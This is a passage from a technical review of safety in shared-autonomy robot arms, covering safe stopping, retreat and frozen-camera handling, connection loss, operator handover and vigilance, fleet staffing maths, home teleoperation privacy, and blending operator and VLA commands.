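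SAFI only slightly reduced the robot's success on permitted tasks, from 99.2% with the original policy to 96.9% in one task group and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another. Both halves of the training were necessary. Training on only the holding examples reduced success on permitted tasks to zero. When the holding examples came only from before the gripper closed, the policy finished the forbidden task after 100% of takeovers in one group and 98.7% in the other. A policy evidently has to be trained to stop at the stages where it may need to stop.

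Nearly all of SAFI's remaining failures occurred while the robot was moving a bowl that had stood between a plate and a small dish. After later takeovers, the policy still put the bowl on the plate in 27.5% of runs, and in 37.5% when the researchers let the runs continue for twice as long. By then the gripper was still touching the bowl in only 32.5% of runs. None of these runs counted as a drop, partly because the object had to fall more than 10 centimeters.

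A simple program that commanded the arm to hold still did better. It kept the robot from finishing the task in all four bowl positions, and the gripper kept its hold every time. This comparison favors the program, because Liu and colleagues selected only tasks in which scripted holding had already worked. That selection also makes SAFI's record of no incidents less surprising and means the method suits only tasks where holding is safe. The tests used one type of VLA, with one training run for each forbidden task, and did not include a physical robot.

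An ordinary program should hold the kitchen arm in place whenever the safety layer detects that the arm must stop. SAFI would be useful as a second defense when the VLA has control and no other part of the system has detected that the task is forbidden.

### Backing away from trouble

An arm that holds still may stay wedged against the microwave door, and its job is left unfinished. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot retreat to an earlier position and try again. Its monitor predicts how likely a hazard is and how soon it will occur, separately for the arm, which may collide or get stuck, and for objects, which may be dropped or topple.

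About once a second, a small network uses these predictions to decide whether to let the VLA continue, save the arm's current position as a waypoint, or send the arm back to a saved waypoint. To retreat, the system picks the waypoint with the lowest predicted risk and plans a collision-free path to it. If it finds no such path, the arm doesn't retreat. After a retreat, the VLA proposes new movements from the waypoint. Many VLAs generate movements partly at random, so the second attempt may avoid the hazard.

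Lou and colleagues compared several responses on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each and π0 as the VLA:

| Response to predicted danger | Task success | Runs with an arm hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New movement from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SAFE monitor, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE monitor, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
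| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Retrying from the same position helped much less with arm hazards, because an arm that is already wedged may stay wedged whatever it tries next. SafeLoop outperformed the SAFE monitor mainly in protecting objects. SAFE often raised its score only after the robot had dropped something. In 25 runs per task on a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% on average and kept task success about the same.

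A version of SafeLoop that simply halted whenever its predictor detected danger almost never completed its tasks. This is weak evidence against halting in shared autonomy, because the test had no operator to take over the halted robot.

A retreat restores the arm's position but doesn't undo other effects, such as spilled water. The predicted risk was low when the waypoint was saved, but the scene may have changed since then. For example, someone may have put a hand where the arm was a few seconds ago. SafeLoop also makes only one decision per second, so an arm moving at 0.25 meters per second travels 25 centimeters between decisions. The kitchen arm should therefore brake first and retreat only after checking the way back.

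### When the camera image is old

The robot needs a current view of the kitchen to check the way back. If the camera feed freezes, the VLA keeps planning from an old picture while the arm moves. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects this by comparing the images with readings from the arm's position sensors. If the sensors show that the gripper has moved 10 centimeters but the picture hasn't changed, the picture is probably out of date.

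When images arrived three frames late, ActFovea adjusted them, checked the VLA's proposed movements, and let the robot continue. This raised task success in simulation from 76.2% to 86.0%. When the image froze, ActFovea ended the task with what Yu and colleagues call safe failure. The robot may make one small backward movement, then stops moving and repeats its last gripper command so that it doesn't drop what it is holding.

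Yu and colleagues tested this procedure in 2,000 simulated episodes with frozen images, and every episode ended in safe failure. The robot executed an average of two more actions after it detected the problem, compared with about 259 without the procedure.

A simpler rule, which held the arm still whenever images were old or repeated, did badly in both tests. With a constant short delay, the robot never finished a task. With frozen images, the rule held the arm still in 97% of its decisions but never ended the task, so Yu and colleagues counted all of its episodes as unprotected. That seems fair even though the arm was mostly still, because an arm that waits indefinitely for a new image may keep a full glass in the air for hours. Holding needs a time limit, after which the robot ends the task and calls someone.

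Yu and colleagues' safe failure suppresses movement but doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid a collision. A frozen image can also mislead a remote operator who sees the same feed. The operator's screen should show how old the image is, and the robot should not accept steering commands based on a frozen image.

### When holding still is the danger

In July 1984 a robot at a die-casting company pinned a worker against a steel safety pole. According to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, the robot stalled when it touched him but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague found him after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Coworkers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, and he came free only after someone fetched a second one from another robot. He died five days later. *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins,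 1990) describes another death, in which a robot's tool pressed down on a man's chest.

A robot that holds its position can keep pushing against whatever blocks it. Cutting the power may not free a trapped hand either, because the brakes then lock the joints. The arm has to back off a few centimeters or become loose enough for the person to push it away. The Machinery Regulation allows for this by letting an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary. People in the kitchen also need a way to free themselves without the remote operator, who may not see that the arm has trapped someone. If the robot can't tell a hand from a cupboard door, it should assume it has touched a hand.

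Heat is a slower danger. If the arm stops with a plastic bowl above a lit burner, the bowl will melt while everyone waits. The arm should move the bowl to a place the designers chose beforehand, if the path is clear.

The arm needs a different response when it shares a load with a person. Suppose they are carrying a heavy tray together. A sudden stop may pull the tray out of the person's hands, and letting go would leave them with the whole weight. The arm should slow down gradually and keep carrying its share until the tray is on the counter.

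Stopping can also be unsafe for other machines. *Physical AI* gives the example of a legged robot that falls because it freezes mid-stride. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) discusses remotely driven road vehicles, where braking in a straight line can be unsafe because of the traffic behind. Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions of SAFI could learn to put an object down or withdraw from contact, but nobody has tested that yet.

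### When the connection drops

The operator may also stop sending commands while steering, so the robot needs a limit on how long the last command stays valid. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) treats a command as out of date after half a second. The arm then receives no new target and holds the last one.

How far an arm moves in that half second depends on what the joystick controls. If the last command was a position, the arm goes there and stops. If it was a speed, such as "move left at 0.25 meters per second", the arm travels up to 12.5 centimeters before the command expires. A shorter time limit reduces this distance but stops the arm more often on a poor connection.

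A complete stop can take longer than the limit. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports 12 trials that interrupted a humanoid's connection in four ways, for example by switching off the wireless access point. The robot reached a stable standing position in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

Some systems carry on without the operator. In *Prompt2Auto* (2025), a robot that loses its connection finishes the current skill by itself. Zhang and colleagues' system, TEAR, can hand control to a VLA that runs on the robot, based on the quality of the connection and camera evidence of how the task is going. In tests where the connection changed every eight seconds and sometimes failed completely, task success was close to that of continuous teleoperation, although the operator controlled only 20% to 27% of the steps. Success was 30 to 40 percentage points higher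 than with the VLA alone, but each method had only ten runs per setting, so the difference is only three or four runs.

If the connection to the operator is lost, it is reasonable for the VLA to carry on if the robot was doing well and the next step is harmless. It is a bad idea if the operator took over because the VLA was about to drop the glass, since the same VLA would then be handling the glass again. The kitchen arm should therefore record why the operator is in control. If an alarm caused the takeover, the arm should hold the glass or put it down. If the operator was only watching, the arm can finish putting the bowl on the microwave's turntable, but it should not start the microwave.

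Reconnecting also carries risks. Commands delayed in the network may arrive all at once, so the robot has to discard them. If the arm copies the position of a hand-held controller, and the operator moved the controller 20 centimeters during the interruption, the arm could suddenly jump the same distance.

The remotely controlled haircutting robot in *TeleHairing* (2026) avoids such jumps by taking the positions at the moment control resumes as its new starting point. In five trials on a mannequin, the researchers covered and uncovered the marker the robot was tracking. The robot resumed 23 times, with a small first movement. After a protective stop by the arm's own safety system, someone had to reset the arm by hand before teleoperation could continue. A kitchen arm with an operator in another building would therefore need someone on site to reset it after such a stop.

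### Handing over the kitchen arm

Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from standards, regulations and research. Their examples include a robot that enters a safe mode or alerts a person when it fails, and a person who authorizes the restart. Suppose the monitor predicts that the kitchen arm, which is carrying a full glass to the other end of the counter, is about to hit the cupboard. The handover could go as follows:

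1. The arm stops. The safety layer discards the rest of the VLA's action chunk, brakes the arm along its path and holds it there with the motors on. If the arm is pressing against a person, it backs off instead.
2. The robot secures the load. It keeps the gripper closed and the glass level. If a current image shows free space on the counter below, the arm can slowly lower the glass. Otherwise it keeps holding.
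3. The robot tells the operator why it stopped. The screen might read: "Stopped before hitting the cupboard. Holding a full glass. Picture is 0.2 seconds old."
4. The operator confirms control. The robot first checks that the connection works and that the joystick is at rest. The operator then presses a button, and the screen shows "You have control". Only now does the joystick move the arm, and the VLA's commands no longer reach the motors.

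Without the last step, the operator might assume that the robot is still dealing with the problem while the robot waits for the operator. An operator startled by the alarm might also push the joystick before looking at the picture and send the glass into the cupboard. The Machinery Regulation requires that when one control position is in use, the others are locked out, except for their stop buttons, so someone in the kitchen can still stop the arm after the remote operator has taken control.

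If nobody confirms within a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, the robot should keep the load secure and call a second person. It should not give control back to the VLA just because the operator hasn't answered. Even when the operator answers, the arm may not be able to continue the job after a safe stop, because the glass may be out of the camera's view or the arm may be too close to the cupboard to turn. The operator then has to decide whether to steer the arm clear, give up the task, or ask someone in the kitchen to take the glass.

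## What an operator can be relied on to notice and do

Such a handover works only if the operator notices the request to take over, understands the scene and can steer well enough to save the glass. Operators get less practice at these skills as the robot fails less often. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

### The hard cases are left for the person

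Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In the kitchen, the arm moves the easy bowls and the operator handles the one that has rolled behind the toaster. The operator also has to watch the arm and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires skill with the controls, and that skill fades without use. Experienced plant operators change a setting with few actions and the plant moves smoothly to its new state, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and correct. According to Bainbridge, a formerly skilled operator who has only been watching may now perform like an inexperienced one. They may also struggle to tell whether the machine is faulty or their own last command was clumsy.

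The operator also needs to know the current situation. Plant operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to a stopped arm starts with only a camera image of a gripper and a glass. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job takes more skill than usual from an operator who has had less practice.

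Some of this applies less to a kitchen. A refinery takes years to understand, but nearly everyone knows that a glass at the edge of a counter can fall. Remote operators are more likely to lack a feel for the arm, such as how far it can reach and how quickly it responds. Unlike an aircraft, an arm can usually stop, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

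The operator can also make the system safer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes treating variation in how people work as a liability, and argues that most safety measures depend on that variation. An operator who can't tell whether a bowl is metal may phone the kitchen and ask someone to tap it with a spoon, even if no designer listed that as an option.

### When people step in

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared people with different amounts of experience. Its 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by giving it a point to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same run until they stepped in. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck, and the researchers measured when each person acted relative to the moment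 when it had been stuck for ten seconds.

The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with substantial experience. Novices tended to react to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to free itself. The choice of tunnel affected timing more than experience did.

Neither habit is safe in every situation. A novice may interrupt a gripper that was about to find the rim by itself, and an expert may wait too long while a glass slides. We also can't learn much about boredom from the experiment, because the researchers had asked people to look for trouble and every run contained some, which made the task much less dull than supervising an arm that succeeds 96% of the time.

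### How long a takeover takes

Measured takeover times for robot arms are hard to find, so designers have to use driving studies instead. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a study of drone control, reviews experiments in which an automated car asked its driver to take over. In one, drivers watching a video had either four or six seconds between the request and a patch of fog. Their response times did not differ significantly between the two intervals, apparently because they grabbed the wheel at once without assessing the road. When an explanation appeared with the request, they grabbed the wheel significantly later.

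The time a driver takes to grab the wheel is therefore a poor estimate of the time needed to understand a situation. A remote operator may also need longer than a driver. The driver is already in the car and can look through the windshield, whereas the operator may be watching another robot's kitchen and then have to switch to this one over delayed video. This is another reason to stop the arm before the operator takes over.

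For robot arms, *HATS* (2026) measures only the software's share of the delay. In its system, a person steers some arms while a software agent controls others, and the person can stop the agent by speaking. Speech recognition took 1.5 seconds, in which an arm moving at 25 centimeters per second travels 37.5 centimeters. Spoken interventions worked in 90% of collision tests, and the only failure came from a transcription error. Without supervision, every test failed. Speech is evidently useful for correcting an arm, but the system also has a physical emergency stop, and the kitchen arm should too.

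### Watching without seeing

According to vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Asking the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concludes that software has to watch for rare faults and alert the operator with a sound.

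After weeks without a problem, the operator probably won't notice if the monitor itself stops working. A second program should therefore check that the monitor is still producing scores, and the arm should stop if it isn't.

Automation can also hide a failure while it develops. Suppose the bowl is slipping and the gripper keeps squeezing harder to hold it. The video looks normal until the gripper reaches its maximum force and the bowl falls. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system monitor its own corrections for unusual changes, as well as watch for the final failure. In the kitchen, the system should alert the operator to a steady rise in gripping force while the bowl is still in the gripper.

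### Approving without checking

An approval requirement depends on the operator reading what the planner proposes. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator reviews 400 proposed steps a day and 2% of them, or eight, are wrong. If the operator catches three quarters of those, two still go ahead. A designer needs to know the real catch rate before counting approval as protection.

In a 1980 study by Ephrath that Bainbridge describes, the whole system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. The kitchen operator must also choose between thinking through each step again, which saves little effort, and trusting the planner, which makes the approval a formality.

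Bainbridge argues that if a person must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow. A language-model planner's proposal to "pick up the plastic bowl" meets that requirement far better than a list of joint angles. The planner's explanations are less dependable. It may add that the bowl is plastic and safe to heat, but this sentence will be just as fluent if the bowl is metal, so the operator can check it only by looking at the bowl.

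It is still largely unclear whether fluent explanations make people miss more errors in robot plans. Wang and colleagues say that keeping users' trust at an appropriate level is one of the challenges for robots that use language models. A company could test this fairly cheaply by showing some operators only the step and the picture, showing others the explanation as well, and counting the wrong plans each group approves. Displaying the robot's confidence may not be enough to keep people alert. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier work by Conlon and others in which novices ignored the confidence levels a robot reported.

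Inserting deliberate mistakes into normal work to keep operators attentive raises the failure rate artificially. Bainbridge advises against this because operators will then stop trusting the system. Recorded cases shown in a separate training session can measure how well operators notice mistakes without this side effect.

### Too many alarms

Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing lights confuses operators and recommends software that analyzes alarms as well as raising them. If a network failure stops ten arms, the operator should get one message about the network instead of ten separate messages about the bowls the arms were handling.

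In the exploration experiment with a learned calling system, the fixed rule issued about 100 alerts an hour and the learned system about 64. Both kinds of alert reduced reported workload, probably because people had to watch less, but the ten-minute sessions were much too short for people to tire of alarms. An operator who gets 64 alerts an hour for a whole shift may react very differently, so a trial should record how response times change from the first hour to the last.

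### Knowing who has control

An operator can also misjudge which mode the robot is in. Suppose the operator pushes the joystick left while the VLA still has control, and the VLA happens to move the arm left. The operator concludes that the joystick is controlling the arm and lets go to stop it, but the arm keeps moving. Systems that hand over small parts of a movement create more opportunities for this confusion than systems that hand over a whole task.

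Designers can signal a change of control through the operator's hands. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), 33 people steered two robot arms with a pair of handles while seeing the work only on a camera display. One task was to hold a test tube with one arm and insert a block with the other. When the robot began to assist, the handles gave a tactile cue, and the person regained control afterward.

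*SPIRIT* (2026) combined tactile feedback with mixed reality, which overlays graphics on the user's view, and had 15 people rate how much each helped them notice shifts in control. These ratings measure whether people feel informed. A stronger test would be to count how often someone steers while the robot has control, or waits while the robot is also waiting. An operator who has put down a vibrating handle can't feel it, so the kitchen arm needs a sound as well as the message on the screen.

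### How many robots one person can look after

Companies want one operator to serve many robots, because paying one person per robot removes much of the benefit of automation. Suppose each of ten robots needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average they need 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 operators, so one person seems to have plenty of spare time.

But the calls can overlap. The probability that none of the ten robots needs help at a given moment is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Exactly one needs it 32% of the time, and two or more need it about 9% of the time. These figures assume that every robot gets help immediately. With a single operator, some have to wait, and more calls may come in meanwhile.

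To estimate the wait, suppose that a robot works for 19 minutes on average before it calls, that a call takes one minute on average, and that both times vary randomly (with exponential distributions). The share of time in which n of N robots are waiting or receiving help is then

P(n) = P(0) × N!/(N − n)! × (1/19)ⁿ

where P(0) is chosen so that all the shares add up to 1. For one operator, this gives:

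| Robots | Operators needed on average | Operator busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 25% | 20% | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 0.5 | 48% | 44% | 41 seconds |
| 20 | 1.0 | 87% | 84% | 3 minutes |

With ten robots, the operator is idle more than half the time, yet nearly half the calls have to wait. With twenty robots, the number that seems to match one operator exactly, the average wait is three minutes. The operator is then idle 13% of the time, only because so many robots are stopped and can't make new calls.

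Switching between robots makes the wait longer. If the operator needs another half minute per call to leave one kitchen and understand the next, each call takes 50% longer and the average wait with ten robots rises from 41 seconds to about 110. Assuming that the robots need help independently is also optimistic, because a bad software update or a network fault can stop every robot at once.

It may also be optimistic to assume that robots need help only 5% of the time. In September 2026 the robot company Figure published results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its humanoids completed 56% of household task trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A 44% failure rate doesn't mean that the robots would need a person 44% of the time, but if robots in new homes needed help even 30% of the time, ten of them would require three operators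 on average, before allowing for any waiting.

One person already oversees several robots in some simpler jobs. Some companies employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Sacra's *1X Technologies* describes a browser dashboard that lets a security operator manage several of 1X's wheeled EVE robots, watch their video and take direct control. A long wait for the operator is usually easier to accept for a patrol robot in a corridor than for an arm holding a full glass. The kitchen arm's calls should therefore go to the operator in order of urgency, and an arm should put its load down if it expects a long wait.

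The factory robot AIR starts under closer supervision. Embodied AI (2026), its Swiss maker, says that an operator controls the robot at the start of every job, typically for up to a month, while the software learns from the recordings. The operator then stays available for unfamiliar situations. At first, the operator will have had plenty of recent practice. A year later, or if someone new has the job, the operator will lack that practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

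### Remote operators in the home

1X, an American company that sells a humanoid robot called NEO, runs the best-known home service of this kind. The company announced a price of $20,000 and said that owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through chores it didn't know (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Børnich, the chief executive, has acknowledged that remote operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

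Such a session avoids some problems of a sudden takeover, because the expert has an appointment, knows the chore and can steer from the beginning. But the owner has to plan ahead, and the company needs a person's full attention for each robot in use. The robot can also perform poorly under remote control. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (November 2026) recounts an early press trial in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

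The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about an adult's eye level. The expert can also hear what happens there, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Several controls limit this access:

- The owner schedules each session, lets the expert in by voice or phone, and can end the session at any time.
- Lights around the robot's ears change color while a person is connected.
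- 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.
- Owners can refuse to let 1X use their data to improve the robot.

The lights show everyone nearby who has control, including visitors who have never seen the app. The other measures are less complete. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on a table. Blocking off a bathroom keeps it private, but the robot then can't clean it, even when working alone. NEO may also send some sensor data to the company's servers during autonomous work, although 1X says it doesn't store that data there.

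Getting consent from a whole household is harder than getting it from the buyer. Anyone who accepts 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) also consents to the company's privacy policy, but a visiting friend or a cleaner hasn't agreed to either. For the kitchen arm, the remote operator's camera should be off between calls, and the light that shows when an operator is connected should be visible from the door.

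Consent also doesn't prevent leaks. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labeled the images and shared some, including one of a woman on a toilet, in closed social-media groups. The vacuum's maker and the labeling company called this a breach of contract. Børnich concedes that security breaches remain a risk for NEO, even with several layers of protection.

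TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports mixed reactions in a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers about a home robot that learns from data in the home and that a person can control remotely. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, while 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

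1X began production at a factory in California in late April 2026 and gave its own employees priority for the first robots, which they tried at home. As of November, some American customers were due to receive theirs before the end of the year, and customers in other countries from 2027. The company expects to need fewer remote experts over time. In January it introduced a model that generates a short video of the task and then turns it into movements, although it took 12 seconds to compute five seconds of movement. The first robots are blocked from all cooking, so preventing a kitchen fire does not depend only on the remote expert's skill.

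### Helping the operator do better

The driving studies suggest that the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. Drivers generally preferred to get an explanation of the problem 30 seconds before the critical situation and a request to take over 15 seconds before it, rather than both messages together or no early alert. A robot's failure monitor can rarely give 30 seconds' notice, but the planner often can. If the next step in the plan is to grip a thin rim, for example, the planner can alert the operator to be ready. After a failure without warning, the screen should first show only a short reason, and show the details if the operator clicks for them.

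A replay of the last few seconds could supply some of the context that Bainbridge's plant operators got by arriving early. It would show that the glass slipped before the arm stopped, which a still picture can't. Watching the replay takes time, so the operator should be able to skip it. The screen must clearly label it as a recording, or the operator may steer the arm based on an old scene. Replays for arm operators still need a proper test. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) offers suitable measures from its work with a remote mobile robot, including reaction time to changes and accuracy on a second task done at the same time.

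A limit on calls per operator also limits how many robots each operator can look after. In the calculation above, each robot calls about three times an hour, so an operator who should get no more than 12 calls an hour can look after four robots. If the company assigns ten robots to one operator and suppresses the extra calls, some of those calls will be about real failures. To use ten robots, it has to improve them or hire more people.

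Longer interventions also reduce how often the operator is called, but they can require more steering overall. In simulated fabric smoothing, the two-threshold method from Hoque and colleagues required more actions from the supervisor than the older method. The extra steering is worthwhile if the operator needs half a minute to understand each new scene, but not if they are already watching the arm.

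Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift to keep their skills from fading. The kitchen operator could steer every twentieth bowl, which takes little time when nothing is wrong. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of the arm, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one, with the same joystick and video delay. Because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, operators should also practice responses that work for many faults, such as lowering the load onto the nearest clear surface or asking someone in the kitchen to take it.

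## Combining the operator's commands with the robot's

When the operator pushes the joystick while the VLA is moving the arm, the system has two commands for one gripper. It can follow only the operator's command, average the two, or feed the operator's command into the VLA to influence the next movement.

After an alarm, it is safest to ignore the VLA's commands, since the VLA may have caused the problem. But many corrections are small. If the gripper is about to miss the bowl's rim by two centimeters, the operator only wants to shift it sideways, and it would help if the VLA kept controlling the height and wrist angle.

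### Averaging the two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa set out the standard formula for averaging in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) and developed it in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). They call the method policy blending:

blended command = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × robot's command

The arbitration weight α is the robot's share of the combined command. Suppose the operator steers left at 10 centimeters per second and the robot wants to go forward at the same speed. With α = 0.3, the gripper moves left at 7 centimeters per second and forward at 3.

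In their system, the robot predicts which object the operator wants, plans a path to it, and raises α as it becomes more confident. One simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the gripper's distance to the object and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If D is 40 centimeters and the gripper is 10 centimeters from the bowl, the confidence is 0.75.

Predicting that the operator wants the nearest object can fail, because an operator reaching past a glass for a bowl is closer to the glass for a while. The robot's predictions were more accurate when it also used the starting point of the movement and chose the object for which the route so far was the smallest detour.

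Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people grasp objects with two versions of this help. The timid version never took full control, while the aggressive one did so as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Aggressive help saved time on hard tasks when the robot guessed correctly, but wrong guesses wasted so much time that it was faster overall only if the robot was wrong less than 16% of the time. Some participants followed the robot's motion without realizing they were no longer in control.

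Averaging can also make the two commands cancel out. If the operator pushes left, the robot pushes right equally hard and α is 0.5, the arm stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the operator can always get it moving again with a different command, except in contrived cases where the robot cancels every command the operator might give. But that different command may not take the gripper where it needs to go.

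### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that must settle on one goal can't help much while it is unsure. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, therefore had the robot keep a probability for every possible goal and help with all of them at once. For each movement a that it could make now, it estimates

Q(a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(a)

Here b(g) is the probability that the operator wants goal g, and Q_g(a) is the expected cost of reaching g after movement a, with a penalty for deviating from the joystick command. The robot chooses movements that reduce the total.

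Suppose both bowls are 40 centimeters ahead of the gripper, the plastic one 10 centimeters to the left and the metal one 10 centimeters to the right. The robot gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6. If the cost rises evenly with distance, the pulls to the left and right nearly cancel, leaving a pull of 0.05 to the left and 0.97 forward on a scale where 1 is full strength. The robot can therefore move the gripper forward while the operator is still choosing. Once the gripper is directly between the bowls, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot leaves the choice to the operator.

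The probabilities come only from the joystick, not from how the arm moves. Otherwise the robot would drift toward one bowl, treat its own movement as evidence that the operator wanted that bowl, and become more confident for no good reason.

Ten people with robotics experience used the method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joystick less than with policy blending, but tended to prefer blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), though with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own". Those who preferred blending had often pushed against the robot, while one who preferred the new method let the robot do most of the task and only corrected its course.

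A newer system from Amazon suggests that early help need not feel like a loss of control. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, inferred the goal from the operator's joystick and gaze, and set the robot's share by how concentrated the probabilities were. They used entropy, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain:

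robot's share = 1 − entropy/maximum entropy

Twenty people picked items out of a bin that held six possible targets. They took 4.4 seconds per item with one system and 11.2 seconds with another that helped only near a target it knew in advance. They felt about equally in control with both systems.

If the robot is certain that the operator wants one of two bowls among six objects but has no idea which, the entropy formula still gives it a 61% share of the control, and its help pulls the gripper toward the point midway between the bowls. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a system that gives the person more control where the robot's options point in different directions, such as between two objects or in front of an obstacle, and less where they agree. This seems the better rule for choosing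 between bowls, but they tested it only in simulation, with simulated users.

All of these methods need a list of goals and a way to plan a movement to each. A VLA normally provides neither. It outputs a movement but not a probability for each bowl, so newer systems directly combine the operator's command with that movement.

### Blending with a vision-language-action model

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, applied Dragan and Srinivasa's formula to the output of π0.5 without retraining it. Each command contains three numbers for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The formula blends the first six. When the joystick is at rest, α is 1 and the VLA controls the arm. When the operator moves the stick, one of three rules applies:

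- Takeover sets α to 0, so the arm obeys only the operator.
- Equal blending sets α to 0.5.
- The agreement rule sets α according to how closely the two commands point in the same direction.

The agreement rule measures direction by the cosine of the angle between the commands, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It then calculates

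α = 1/(1 + e^(−6 × cosine))

| Angle between the commands | Cosine | Robot's share α |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.002 |

Suppose the VLA is moving the gripper forward at 10 centimeters per second, and the operator pushes left with the same strength. The commands are perpendicular, so the gripper moves diagonally, at 5 centimeters per second forward and 5 to the left. If the operator also pulls the stick back a little, so that the angle between the commands is 120°, the arm follows the operator's command almost exactly. But if the operator pushes left and a little forward, at 60° to the VLA's command, the VLA's command gets 95% of the weight and the gripper drifts left at only 0.4 centimeters per second. Operators would have to learn that making a small sideways correction may require pulling backward too.

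The gripper follows a separate rule, because a half-open gripper could drop the bowl. On the real robot, when the operator opens or closes the gripper, the VLA can't change it back for five seconds. In simulation, the lock ends once the VLA has tried to switch the gripper twice. The lock reduces accidental drops, but five seconds may be too short if the operator is still carrying a glass.

Fourteen able-bodied people tried the three rules and plain teleoperation in simulation, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm, seen through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They had three attempts per task with each method and did not know which method was active. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, NASA-TLX, and runs from 0 to 100:

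| Method | Success, real arm | Time under human control | Workload | Success, simulation | Time under human control | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 0% | – | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Teleoperation | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 | 44.0% | 100% | 49.0 |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 44.3% | 36.2 | 65.5% | 32.2% | 32.2 |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 45.4% | 38.5 | 44.0% | 46.5% | 53.1 |
| Agreement rule | 67.2% | 43.0% | 41.2 | 75.0% | 42.9% | 31.1 |

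On the real arm, every combination of person and VLA succeeded far more often than either alone. In simulation, equal blending did no better than teleoperation, and operators found it slightly harder. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task required a long movement in the direction opposite to the VLA's command. With α fixed at 0.5, the VLA's command cancels much of the operator's, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's standstill. Takeover removes the VLA's command, and the agreement rule reduces it to almost nothing when the two commands are opposed.

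The simplest rule, takeover, did best on the real arm, where six of the 13 participants ranked it first, more than for any other method. In simulation, seven participants ranked the agreement rule first and six ranked takeover first. Zhou and colleagues tested each rule against teleoperation but not against the other two, so the study doesn't show whether takeover or the agreement rule is better. But takeover's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from letting the VLA resume whenever the operator lets go, which requires no blending.

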